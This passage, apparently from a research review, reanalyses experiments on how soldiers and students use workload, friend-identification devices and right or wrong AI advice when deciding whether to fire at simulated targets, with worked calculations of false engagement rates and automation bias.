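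The busier students were 77.1 percent accurate on the two main tasks, weapon release and counting symbols in an image, compared with 80.9 percent for the less busy students. They also left about 12 weapon-release requests unopened, compared with about six for the others. On the weapon-release requests, the busier students agreed with the software 70.5 percent of the time, and the less busy students 75.4 percent. If workload made people rely on the software, the busier students would be expected to agree with it more often.

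Part of the difference may come from the scoring. For students who had to approve each release, a request that timed out counted both as an error and as a failure to follow the software, so missed deadlines could lower the accuracy and reliance figures even if the students' judgment hadn't changed. Lin does not separate wrongly authorised releases from wrongly refused ones, so the results can't show whether busier students attacked more allied tanks. When attacks went ahead unless a student vetoed them, an unopened request could also let a wrong attack proceed.

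### Sudden changes and long quiet watches

Workload can change abruptly in practice, for example when more drones arrive, but in most of these experiments it stays roughly constant within a session. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies with 34 participants in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

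The first study, with 16 people, used swarms of 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two between clips. After a small increase, people rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. Accuracy hardly changed. The second study, with 18 people, included larger changes. When the number changed by eight or more, the lingering effect on ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

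Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large jump "resets" the operator. The abstract of their preprint also described a reset, but their formal hypothesis there was the opposite, that larger jumps would push workload further from the baseline. In the published version, they predict the reset from the start. The reset is best treated as an idea that the data suggested and that still needs its own test. The samples are small, and the paper presents the patterns in graphs without significance tests.

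The studies measured how well participants monitored drones, and nobody had to fire or decide whether a target was hostile. Losing track of a drone's colour is a very different error from shooting a friend. The results still suggest that researchers should examine the first decisions after a jump in workload separately, because an average over the whole session could hide a brief rise in errors.

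Workload jumps most at the end of a long quiet watch, when a soldier suddenly has five seconds to judge a figure in a window. The soldier is inattentive by then, and may be startled into firing or may accept whatever label the software shows. Burke pointed out in 2007 that soldiers often go from waiting to extreme demand, but that researchers had little data on such transitions.

Lin's less busy students became less engaged over the hour, although the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). They were still more accurate than the busier students. But they had six tasks a minute, which is a fairly steady workload, so this is poor evidence that underload is safe. Hunt and colleagues did not test underload either, because their participants had a new clip to judge every few seconds.

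A proper test of underload would compare a quiet two-hour watch with a moderately busy one, both ending with the same scene of one civilian at a window. It would be expensive because each person would provide only one decision. Detecting a rise in the false engagement rate from 10 to 25 percent would take about 97 people in each group, at the usual significance level and power. Both groups should know how likely the next figure is to be an enemy, so that the experimenter doesn't mistake a shift in expectations for an effect of underload.

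### Separating workload from time pressure

A second task uses up time as well as attention. If a target is visible for four seconds and the soldier spends two of them finishing a sum, only two remain for looking. The shorter look could cause more wrong shots even if the arithmetic doesn't otherwise affect judgment. In Lin's experiment, the busier students reported significantly more time pressure, although the deadline for each weapon release was the same for everyone. The rise in rated mental demand was less clear (p = 0.079).

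The basic solution, which Kerick and Allender used, is to test long and short exposures, each with and without the second task. This shows the effect of each factor and whether each makes the other's effect worse. For example, a second task might be harmless when targets stay up for six seconds but dangerous when they stay up for two.

Crossing workload with time pressure does not fully separate their effects, because the second task can still shorten the time a soldier spends looking at the target. An experimenter can use an eye tracker to start the deadline only when the soldier first looks at the target. If the second task still raises the false engagement rate, the cause can't be viewing time lost before that first look. Soldiers could also hold information in memory, such as three radio call signs, instead of answering questions while the target is visible. This adds workload without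 giving them another task to finish before they respond to the target.

To detect a rise in wrong shots from 1.2 to 2.4 percent, such an experiment also needs about 1,900 friendly targets per condition, before any adjustment for repeated decisions by the same person. Kerick and Allender had 648 with arithmetic and 648 without. Making friends and enemies harder to tell apart would reduce the number needed, provided that someone with enough time to look could still distinguish them.

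## Changing the reliability of automatic target identification

In the workload experiments, researchers mostly varied the operator's other tasks and did not change the machine's accuracy. Researchers who do change it can vary how often the machine's identifications are right and whether its errors are mainly false alarms or misses. The simplest automatic identification systems recognise only friendly forces.

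### How a "friend or unknown" device works

When the soldier at the remote gun aims at a figure and presses a button, an interrogator on the gun could send a coded laser query. If the figure is wearing a working transponder, it would decode the query and reply, and the soldier would see "friend". If no reply arrived, the soldier would see "unknown". Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, describes a version for foot soldiers, with the interrogator on the rifle and the transponder on the helmet. A US system for vehicles did the same with millimetre-wave radio in less than a second, at ranges of up to 5.5 kilometres.

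"Unknown" means only that the device received no valid reply. The target could be an enemy, a civilian, an ally without a transponder, or a friend whose transponder has failed. Dust, humidity or a wall can also block the signal. To interpret an "unknown", the soldier needs to know how often the device recognises friends, and roughly how many friends, enemies and civilians are in the area.

### The probability that an "unknown" is friendly

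Take 100 targets, half of them friendly and half enemy, and assume that the device never marks an enemy as a friend. If it recognises 90 percent of friends, it shows "unknown" for 5 friends and all 50 enemies, so 5 of the 55 unknowns are friendly, or 9 percent. If it recognises only 60 percent of friends, 20 of the 70 unknowns are friendly, or 29 percent. In general:

P(friend | unknown) = f(1 − r) / (f(1 − r) + 1 − f)

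Here f is the share of targets that are friendly, and r is the share of friends that the device recognises.

The mix of targets matters as much as the device. With ten friends for every enemy, even the 90 percent device fails to recognise one friend for every enemy, so half of all unknowns are friendly. Civilians add a risk that better transponders can't remove. If 20 civilians join the original 100 targets, the 90 percent device shows "unknown" for 5 friends, 20 civilians and 50 enemies, so a third of the unknowns are forbidden targets. A device that recognised every friend would lower that share only to 29 percent.

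The word "reliability" is also ambiguous for these devices. The weaker device above recognises 60 percent of friends. When it signals "unknown", the target is an enemy 71 percent of the time. If every "unknown" is taken to mean "enemy", the device classifies 80 of the 100 targets correctly. A paper could therefore describe this one device as 60, 71 or 80 percent reliable, depending on the definition it uses.

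### Experiments with aids that recognise friends

In Kogler's 2003 live-fire study, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers used a rifle with an identification system that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable, while wearing goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees. Both the goggles and the system's reliability significantly affected friendly fire, but neither significantly changed the number of enemies missed. With only 12 soldiers, the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect on missed enemies.

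Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested two aids in the video game they had used for their earlier study of uncertain target features. One was a rifle-mounted light that turned blue when the participant queried a friend. The other was a tracker, a hand-held map that showed each friendly soldier as a blue dot. Twenty-four volunteers played once with each aid and once with neither, in varied order. Both aids reduced attacks on friends and increased attacks on enemies. The paper's test statistics imply that the false engagement rate fell by about 8 percentage points and the hit rate rose by about 10. Participants in pilot studies had been too cautious, so the instructions described an enemy plan to attack an orphanage. The rates without an aid therefore partly reflect that story.

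In a second experiment, Bryant and Smith made the tracker's dots lag 10 seconds behind the soldiers' real positions. Hit rates stayed above 90 percent, but the false engagement rate rose by about 18 percentage points, again judging from the test statistics. Unlike a "friend or unknown" light, the delayed tracker would have shown no dot where a friend had just walked into view, and participants could easily have taken the missing dot as evidence of an enemy.

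Telling participants about the lag made no detectable difference. But everyone did the block with the warning straight after the block without it, and some had probably noticed the lag by then. The warning also gave them no way to work out where a friend had moved in the last 10 seconds. Bryant and Smith conclude that the lag left sensitivity (d') unchanged, but their test could have missed a drop of almost 0.8, and some drop is likely if wrong shots rise while hits hold steady.

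### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

Telling participants how reliable the aid was seems to have worked better in related Canadian experiments by Wang, Neyedli, Jamieson and Hollands, who published their main results in 2009 and 2011. Bryant summarises three of them. In the first, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability from experience. Those who trusted it more also relied on it more, but their trust did not match its accuracy. Participants' trust and reliance became more appropriate when the experimenters told them the true reliability. In the second, the experimenters changed how the aid was activated and how it displayed its answer, which affected trust but generally not reliance.

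The third experiment compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability during the task. A graphic that faded as reliability fell improved sensitivity. Participants also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability and its identification appeared in one display instead of two.

Wang and colleagues measured how appropriate each participant's criterion was by calculating the criterion that an ideal operator would use after seeing "unknown" and finding how far the participant's was from it. The table below gives the ideal criterion for the two devices in the earlier example, using c = ln(R)/d'. The values are for an operator who never fires at a target marked "friend", has a d' of 2 when judging by eye, and regards a false engagement and a missed enemy as equally bad. R is then the number of friends per enemy among the unknowns, which is 0.4 for the 60 percent device and 0.1 for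 the 90 percent device.

| | No device | Device recognises 60% of friends | Device recognises 90% of friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best criterion for an "unknown" | 0 | −0.46 | −1.15 |
| Unrecognised friends attacked | 16% | 29% | 56% |
| All friends attacked | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| Enemies attacked | 84% | 93% | 98% |

When the device identifies 60 percent of friends, an operator who fires at every unknown relies on it too much and attacks the other 40 percent. An operator who keeps the same criterion for firing as without a device relies on it too little, and fails to fire at 16 percent of enemies when this could be reduced to 7 percent.

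Appropriate reliance does not always mean fewer mistaken engagements. An operator who overrates a poor device should become more cautious after learning its true reliability, but one who underrates a good device should become more willing to fire at targets it marks as unknown, and will then attack more of the friendly targets that the device fails to recognise. Studies that tell operators how reliable a device is should therefore report the false engagement rate as well as how close their reliance came to the ideal.

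### False alarms and misses

Software that marks people as hostile can miss gunmen or mark civilians by mistake. Like an operator, it has a sensitivity and a criterion, which is its threshold for marking someone. If the designer lowers that threshold, the software misses fewer gunmen but marks more civilians.

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) varied only the threshold. Seventy people from a Canadian university searched sonar images for sea mines, which were present in half of the images. Software drew a box around anything it identified as a mine. It was right in 83 percent of images at both thresholds but made different errors at each. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

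| Setting | Mine-free images with a box | Mines without a box | A box is right | No box is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 12% | 22% | 87% | 80% |
| More false alarms | 24% | 10% | 79% | 88% |

At the second setting, an ideal operator would rely less on a box and more on the absence of one. In practice, false alarms may lead people to start ignoring alerts, including correct ones, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms made people less willing both to act on an alert and to relax when there was none, while misses only made them less willing to relax. If the software marks too many civilians as hostile, a soldier may at first shoot some of them because they are marked, and later ignore a correct warning about a gunman.

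When targets are rare, a larger share of a machine's alerts and an operator's attacks are wrong. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, a box would be correct about 6 percent of the time at the first setting and 4 percent at the second.

Half of Knocton and colleagues' participants knew which setting was in use. Those who didn't know were more willing to report a mine when the software raised more false alarms, although mines were no more common. The informed participants' willingness hardly changed. They also trusted the software more than the uninformed group did, but they were not significantly better at finding mines. The setting itself did not affect trust in either group, which is surprising if false alarms are so damaging. Participants got no feedback on their answers during the main task, so many may not have noticed the false alarms.

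The disclosure also overstated the false alarm rate. The script gave it as 24 or 12 percent of "the trials", but those are percentages of the mine-free images, and the shares of all images were 12 and 6 percent. The informed group may have resisted the boxes at the second setting because the script made the software sound worse than it was, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a correct figure.

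The software gave people little help. Unaided participants were right in 84 percent of images once they had practised, compared with 81 and 82 percent with the software. With the setting that produced more false alarms, sensitivity was significantly lower than without the software. In Chen and Terrence's experiment with gunners who also operated a robot, the kind of error people handled better depended on their attention skill, so no single threshold is best for every crew. The designer of a weapon also has to decide how much harm each kind of error does. If the software wrongly marks a civilian as hostile and the operator agrees, the civilian may be killed.

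### Errors that operators can predict

An average reliability can hide a pattern that operators could use. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023), 98 students looked through a simulated periscope and identified each ship's type and heading. Software gave them advice that was right for half of the 96 images. It was always right in clear conditions, right half the time in haze and never right in fog. It was also right for 67 percent of near ships and 33 percent of far ones. These figures imply that, in haze, it was right about every near ship and wrong about every far one, so a student who worked out the pattern could have known when to accept the advice without examining the ship.

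Few participants seem to have done so. They knew that the software struggled in haze and fog, especially at long range, and they learned after each image whether they had been right. The researchers again used d', this time to measure how well participants separated right advice from wrong advice. It was 2.1 with a flat voice. A person who accepted all advice in clear conditions, rejected it all in fog and guessed in haze would have scored about 1.9.

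For one group, the voice's pitch fell when the advice was right and rose, as in a question, when part of it was wrong. This group's d' was 4.5. Random changes in pitch didn't help, and neither did replacing a picture of a camera lens with a humanlike robot. Carter and colleagues conclude that people benefit from information that helps them predict errors, and the comparison supports this. But the size of the benefit is unrealistic, because the rising pitch identified every error. Software that could detect all its own errors could withhold the wrong advice. A real system would sometimes sound certain when its advice was wrong, and an experiment on weapons would need to include such cases.

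Explanations can also lead people to trust a machine more than they should. In studies that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automatic detector. The students trusted the detector at first, but lost trust even in a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. When the experimenters explained why it might make mistakes, trust and reliance recovered, even when the detector was too unreliable to justify them.

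*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) separated these two effects more clearly. Its 193 participants chose which of two unmanned vehicles should carry out a mission, with advice from software that was 65 percent reliable for some people and 90 percent for others. Everyone saw the software's final scores for each vehicle. Half also saw how it had adjusted those scores for hazards such as thunderstorms, so they could spot a hazard it had left out or miscalculated.

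With the fuller explanation, people accepted a correct recommendation and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate 94 percent of the time, up from 88 percent with the basic display. The explanation also cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. With the basic display, people used correct advice less accurately when the software was 65 percent reliable than when it was more reliable. The fuller explanation removed this difference, but it didn't help people reject wrong recommendations. At 90 percent reliability, they rejected 65 percent of wrong recommendations with the fuller explanation and 67 percent without it. The explanation therefore reduced algorithm aversion but not automation bias. In a weapon, it could increase justified attacks without reducing mistaken ones.

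### Whether greater reliability makes rare errors more dangerous

Researchers often argue that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a problem and step in effectively. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, describes this as the "automation conundrum".

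Gegoff and colleagues found some evidence that people reject fewer wrong recommendations when the software is more reliable. With the fuller explanation, people rejected 76 percent of wrong recommendations from the 65 percent reliable software, but only 65 percent from the 90 percent reliable software. The evidence is fairly weak, because reliability had no significant effect with the basic display or across all participants. The two groups were also told different things about the software, that it was "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable", so some of the difference may come from the description rather than from experience with the software.

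Even if the effect is real, it concerns the chance of missing an error once the machine has made one. The total number of missed errors also depends on how many the machine makes. Suppose each system gives 100 recommendations, and every unreliable one is a wrong recommendation. (In the experiment, some had inaccurate information behind them but still named the right vehicle.)

| | 65% reliable | 90% reliable |
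|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 35 | 10 |
| Share that the operator accepts | 24% | 35% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8.4 | 3.5 |

Operators are about one and a half times as likely to accept an error by the more reliable machine as one by the less reliable machine, but the total number of errors they accept falls by more than half. They would have to accept 84 percent of the more reliable machine's errors for the totals to be equal.

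The same pattern appears with the friend-recognition devices, even when the operator isn't careless. The ideal operator in the earlier table attacks 29 percent of the friends that the weaker device fails to recognise and 56 percent of those that the better one fails to recognise, yet the share of all friends attacked falls from 12 to 6 percent. Someone who examined the better device's failures one by one could therefore mistake the ideal operator's decisions for blind trust in the device.

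A more reliable device may not save lives. With a device that recognised 85 percent of friends, an operator who stopped looking and fired at every unknown would attack 15 percent of friends, more than the 12 percent attacked by a careful operator with the 60 percent device. Operators may also use the improvement to fire more. If the ideal operator considers a false engagement ten times as bad as a missed enemy, replacing the 60 percent device with the 90 percent one raises the share of enemies attacked from 62 to 84 percent but only lowers the share of friends attacked from 1.8 to 1.6 percent. If commanders approve more attacks because they trust the machine, the number of deaths can rise even though the rate per target falls.

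The remaining errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If a device recognises 90 percent of friends because one allied unit in ten has no transponders, it labels that unit's members "unknown" every time. They face the 56 percent risk whenever the ideal operator sees them, while everyone else faces almost none. Experimenters should therefore make some failures cluster by unit, place or weather, and report the false engagement rate for each group.

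Measuring how operators respond to rare machine errors requires many decisions. To detect a rise from 24 to 35 percent in the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, at the usual significance level and power, an experimenter needs about 266 machine errors per group. Each group must therefore make roughly 760 decisions with the machine that is right 65 percent of the time, or 2,660 with the one that is right 90 percent of the time, before any allowance for repeated decisions by the same person. Adding errors to shorten the experiment would defeat its purpose, because participants would then be using a less reliable machine.

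## Giving operators right and wrong AI advice on whether to fire

Three recent experiments produced results that seem to conflict on how often people follow wrong AI advice about a target. In one, people changed most of their identifications when a robot contradicted them. In another, military cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice in only about 4 percent of the trials counted. In the third, cadets at a simulated remote gun did about equally well whether the AI labels on their screen were right, wrong or missing. The results differ partly because of how the researchers counted, and much of the remaining difference probably comes from how sure the participants were of what they had seen.

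### A robot that advised at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave 135 students a simulated drone mission with 12 targets. For each target, the student saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. A tick over a picture meant enemies and a wavy line meant civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with the answer. The student then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

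The robot disagreed in half of the trials, whether or not the student was right, so its advice was no better than chance. Students reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed and 1.2 percent of the time when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but after a disagreement their final answers were right only 53.8 percent of the time.

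Students did not follow the robot blindly, though. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, they would have kept 41.7 percent of their right answers and corrected 58.3 percent of their wrong ones. Their final accuracy would then have been about 46 percent:

0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 0.463

If their first answers were as accurate in these trials as in the others, the students must have reversed about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones to reach 53.8 percent. This fits the regression by Holbrook and colleagues, in which the odds of a reversal were 2.3 times higher when the first answer was wrong. Students who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 before the robot spoke, compared with 49 for those who reversed it.

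The drop of 18 percentage points also applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, accuracy stayed at about 72 percent, so accuracy over the whole mission fell to about 63 percent.

Students reversed "enemy" judgments more often than "civilian" ones, with odds about 1.6 times as high. If they made both judgments equally often, they reversed roughly 64 percent of "enemy" judgments and 52 percent of "civilian" ones. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. They had tried to remove any safe option by telling students in the briefing that enemies left alive would go on to harm civilians.

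The published accuracy figures combine wrong changes from "civilian" to "enemy" with wrong changes in the other direction, so they don't give a rate of false engagements.

The students weren't necessarily foolish to trust the robot. It had told them that it could make mistakes, but also that it could process such pictures. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and they couldn't look at the symbol again, so their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. A robot that was right 80 percent of the time, and whose errors were unrelated to the student's, would disagree with a typical student in about 37 percent of trials. It would have about a one in four chance of disagreeing at least six times in 12, so six disagreements didn't prove that the robot was guessing. The students showed automation bias, but they had little way of knowing how poor the advice was. To find out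 whether people adjust to a machine's quality, the experimenters would have needed a second robot that was usually right.

In a second experiment, 423 Americans did the task online with one of three virtual advisers. When the adviser disagreed with them, they reversed 67.3 percent of their identifications. The rate was 67.9 percent with a humanlike robot, 68.9 percent with a talking machine and 65.1 percent with a machine that answered in a text box, so a humanlike appearance explains little of the effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the adviser's ability to do the task at 3.78 and their own at 2.85.

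The accuracy figures for this experiment are inconsistent with its regression. Accuracy reportedly fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent after a disagreement. If participants had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, it would have fallen only to 44.8 percent, so the reported fall implies that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. The regression showed the opposite, and its odds would put final accuracy at about 52 percent. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong, so the first experiment is the safer guide to the loss of accuracy.

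Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real target identification. It tests memory for a symbol, while a soldier operating a gun remotely can often look again at a possible target.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and the aircraft's features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave randomly right or wrong advice, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

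Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. They changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and slightly more often when the round was harder or the adviser was said to be well tested. In a model of the rounds with AI advice, people who knew a little about AI switched most, at about 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those who knew least and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as evidence that a little knowledge encourages automation bias. But they counted switches that corrected a mistake together with switches that abandoned a right answer, so their measure shows how much people relied on the advice, but not whether they relied on it too much.

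*What is Human in Judgment?* analyzes right and wrong advice separately. It compares 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis of errors covers only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
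| Trials in which the person followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Adjusted share of trials with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because their denominators include trials in which the advice was right. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so five rounds per participant should have produced about 1,560 trials with advice for the public and 524 for the cadets, close to the published denominators. The advice was wrong in only about half of these trials. Halving the denominators gives about 18 and 8 percent, which agrees with the adjusted estimates from the regression. The best estimate of the chance that a cadet followed wrong advice is therefore 8.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1.

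Even this rate isn't comparable with the one from the robot experiment. Wrong advice can change an answer for the worse only if the first answer was right, since a wrong first answer agrees with the advice. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up about 11 percent of their right answers when the algorithm contradicted them (8.3 divided by 0.77), and the public about 35 percent. The corresponding figure for the students with the robot was 53 percent.

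A more serious problem is that the count of algorithm aversion seems to include trials in which participants agreed with correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1 percent of trials and cadets in 44.4 percent, and concludes that the groups were similarly averse. But it defines following advice as switching to the recommended answer. Its sample screen shows a participant who has answered "friendly" and then receives the advice "friendly", and keeping that answer would not be a switch.

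The totals also support this reading. The 718 rejections by the public and 229 by cadets amount to about 90 percent of the trials with correct advice, which would be an extraordinary level of distrust. By this count, a cadet whose first answer is right 77 percent of the time and who accepts every piece of correct advice would still show "aversion" in about 38 percent of all trials with AI advice. An equally trusting member of the public would show it in 26 percent. Subtracting these figures from the published rates leaves about 6 percentage points of possible real aversion for the cadets and 19 for the public. So the cadets may have been much less averse to correct advice than the public, even though the published rates are almost identical. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features.

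*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets resist wrong advice, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, since someone who can identify an aircraft has less reason to follow an algorithm than someone who is guessing. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in survey year, recruitment method and share of women. The cadets' low error rate is based on only 20 errors.

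The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. The paper treats this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the well-tested adviser was no more accurate in this experiment than the one still in testing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that cadets can judge an algorithm's accuracy for themselves, though heeding such a description is sensible in an army whose test reports are reliable.

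Participants did not have to fire in this task, and the published errors combine friends mistaken for enemies with enemies mistaken for friends, so, as with the robot experiment, they can't be used to calculate a false engagement rate.

### AI labels at a simulated remote gun

The experiment closest to the situation of the soldier at the remote gun is in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian cadets in August and September 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away, watching 12 clips of about 20 seconds, aiming a crosshair with a mouse and clicking to shoot. The rules allowed cadets to fire only after "positive identification of hostile intent", and the briefing included a warning that civilians in the area carried weapons.

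In the first series of clips, a person came out of a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In the second, a person walked past a friendly soldier and produced a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software. Shooting counted as correct if the person produced a weapon and wrong if the person produced a camera or phone.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on the share of correct decisions. The object in the person's hands had a huge effect in the first series. For the clear version of those clips, with clothing and labels held at their average, the model is:

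ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.84 − 1.72 × D

Here p is the probability of a correct decision, and D is −1 for a rifle and +1 for a camera. For a rifle, the right-hand side is 2.56, so p is 1 / (1 + e^−2.56), or about 93 percent. For a camera, the right-hand side is −0.88, so p is about 29 percent. The correct decision about a camera was to hold fire, so the model implies that cadets shot about 71 percent of the people carrying one.

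The same calculation for all four sets of clips gives these rates:

| Clips | People with a weapon shot | People with a camera or phone shot |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle or camera, clear | 93% | 71% |
| Rifle or camera, blurred | 82% | 86% |
| Gun or phone, clear | 96% | 6% |
| Gun or phone, blurred | 98% | 13% |

In the clear clips, the same cadets had a d' (a measure of how well they told two objects apart) of about 0.9 for the rifle and camera but 3.3 for the gun and phone. In the blurred clips, cadets shot people holding cameras slightly more often than people holding rifles.

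In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe the same experiment at greater length and attribute the high false engagement rate to the camera's unusual shape. They chose it because both soldiers and software will meet unfamiliar objects in real operations. The result shows that one odd object can produce a very high false engagement rate even without AI. It also casts some doubt on the answer key, since about seven in ten trained viewers apparently took the object for a weapon.

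The longer account concludes that the cadets hesitated to fire. It reports that, in the clear clips, they decided correctly 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 percent of the time when they should have fired. The second figure conflicts with the coefficients, which imply that cadets shot well over 90 percent of armed people. Both figures would fit the coefficients if 96.1 percent were the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 68.9 percent the share of shots that were right. In that case, 31 percent of the cadets' shots were at people they should have spared, and the cadets were too ready to fire.

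### How large an effect the labels could have had

A study can find no significant effect even when there is one. In the clear clips, cadets decided correctly 78.6 percent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 percent with no labels and 75.9 percent with incorrect ones. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these figures to the rifle and camera series, but accuracy in that series was only 61 percent, so the figures must cover both series together.

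Fifty-four cadets saw the clear clips and made about 216 decisions for each kind of label. The gap of 2.7 percentage points between correct and incorrect labels therefore has a margin of error of about 8 points, even before allowing for repeated decisions by the same cadet. Correct labels could have been anywhere from 10 points better to 5 points worse than incorrect ones.

The estimate is less certain for people carrying the camera. The coefficient for correct rather than incorrect labels in the clear clips is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21, so values from about −0.41 to 0.41 are compatible with the data. At the upper end, replacing an incorrect label with a correct one would have reduced the share of camera carriers shot from 78 to 62 percent, which is a large enough effect to matter to a commander. An experimenter would need about 1,090 decisions with each kind of label, five times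 as many as the cadets made in the clear clips, to detect an overall fall in accuracy from 80 to 75 percent at the usual significance level and power.

The blurred clips were meant to make the labels more useful, but only 27 cadets saw them. These cadets more often said that correct labels had helped them (38 percent of responses, up from 29 percent with clear clips) and that incorrect labels had hurt them (45 percent, up from 34). But they made the right decision most often with incorrect labels (72.2 percent of the time), followed by correct labels (69.4 percent) and no labels (66.7 percent). With so few decisions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

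Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets ignored the labels partly because they had been told in the briefing that some would be wrong, and partly because people prefer to rely on what they see themselves. Many cadets also reported that they stopped trusting the software once they noticed a mistake. Correct and incorrect labels were equally common by design, so this distrust was justified and isn't evidence of algorithm aversion. The labels also named objects, while under the rules the decision to fire depended on hostile intent, so cadets still had to judge intent even when a label was correct.

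### Firing instructions from a person, a robot and a computer voice

*To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023), a small pilot study, gave participants explicit instructions instead of labels. It tested five students, five officer trainees and four soldiers, each with 54 simulated targets. The instructions came from a person, a small humanoid robot or a computer voice. The experimenters warned participants that the instructions might be wrong and told them the decision was theirs.

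Participants identified 98 to 100 percent of targets correctly and made 93 to 97 percent of firing decisions correctly, whichever source they heard. Because nearly every decision was right, the advice could have had little effect on accuracy. The published scores combine decisions made after right and wrong instructions, so they don't show how often people followed a wrong instruction to fire.

Most of the students ignored the instructions and fired as they saw fit, while the soldiers and trainees waited for the full command. The soldiers still made slightly better firing decisions, averaging 17.3 correct out of 18 to the students' 16.8. In one scenario, trained participants refused an instruction to fire a heavy machine gun because friendly troops were too close. But some soldiers said aloud that they should not shoot and then shot anyway. Better advice would not have prevented these errors,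 which resemble the failures to stop that Wilson and colleagues described in their students.

### Putting the results on one scale

The experiments used different measures, but most of them can be compared by subtracting people's accuracy when the advice was wrong from their accuracy when it was right. The difference would be zero if people ignored the advice and 100 percentage points if they always followed it.

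For the students with the robot, the reversal rates imply final accuracy of about 91 percent when the robot was right and 34 percent when it was wrong, a difference of 57 points. In the aircraft task, the estimated difference is roughly 28 points for the public and 19 for the cadets. Each of these two estimates is the share of trials in which people switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice plus the share in which they switched to a right answer after right advice. They assume that half of the advice was right and that people kept answers the algorithm agreed with. At the remote gun, the difference was about 3 points in the clear clips.

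| Participants | Could they check the target? | Were they warned of errors? | Did they get feedback? | Training | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, students | No, the symbol had gone | Yes, by the robot | No | None required | 57 points |
| *What is Human in Judgment?*, public | Yes, against a guide, with a time limit | Only if the adviser was "still in testing" | In practice only | None required | About 28 points |
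| *What is Human in Judgment?*, cadets | Yes, against a guide, with a time limit | Only if the adviser was "still in testing" | In practice only | Officer training | About 19 points |
| Dobos and colleagues, cadets | Yes, but the camera was misleading | Yes, by the experimenters | No, but some wrong labels were obvious | Officer training | About 3 points |
| Camacho and colleagues, mixed group | Yes | Yes, by the experimenters | None reported | From none to 20 years of service | Not published |

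The difference between the experiments is therefore large even after correcting the denominators. The accuracy of the advice can't explain it, because the robot, the algorithm and the labels were each right about half the time.

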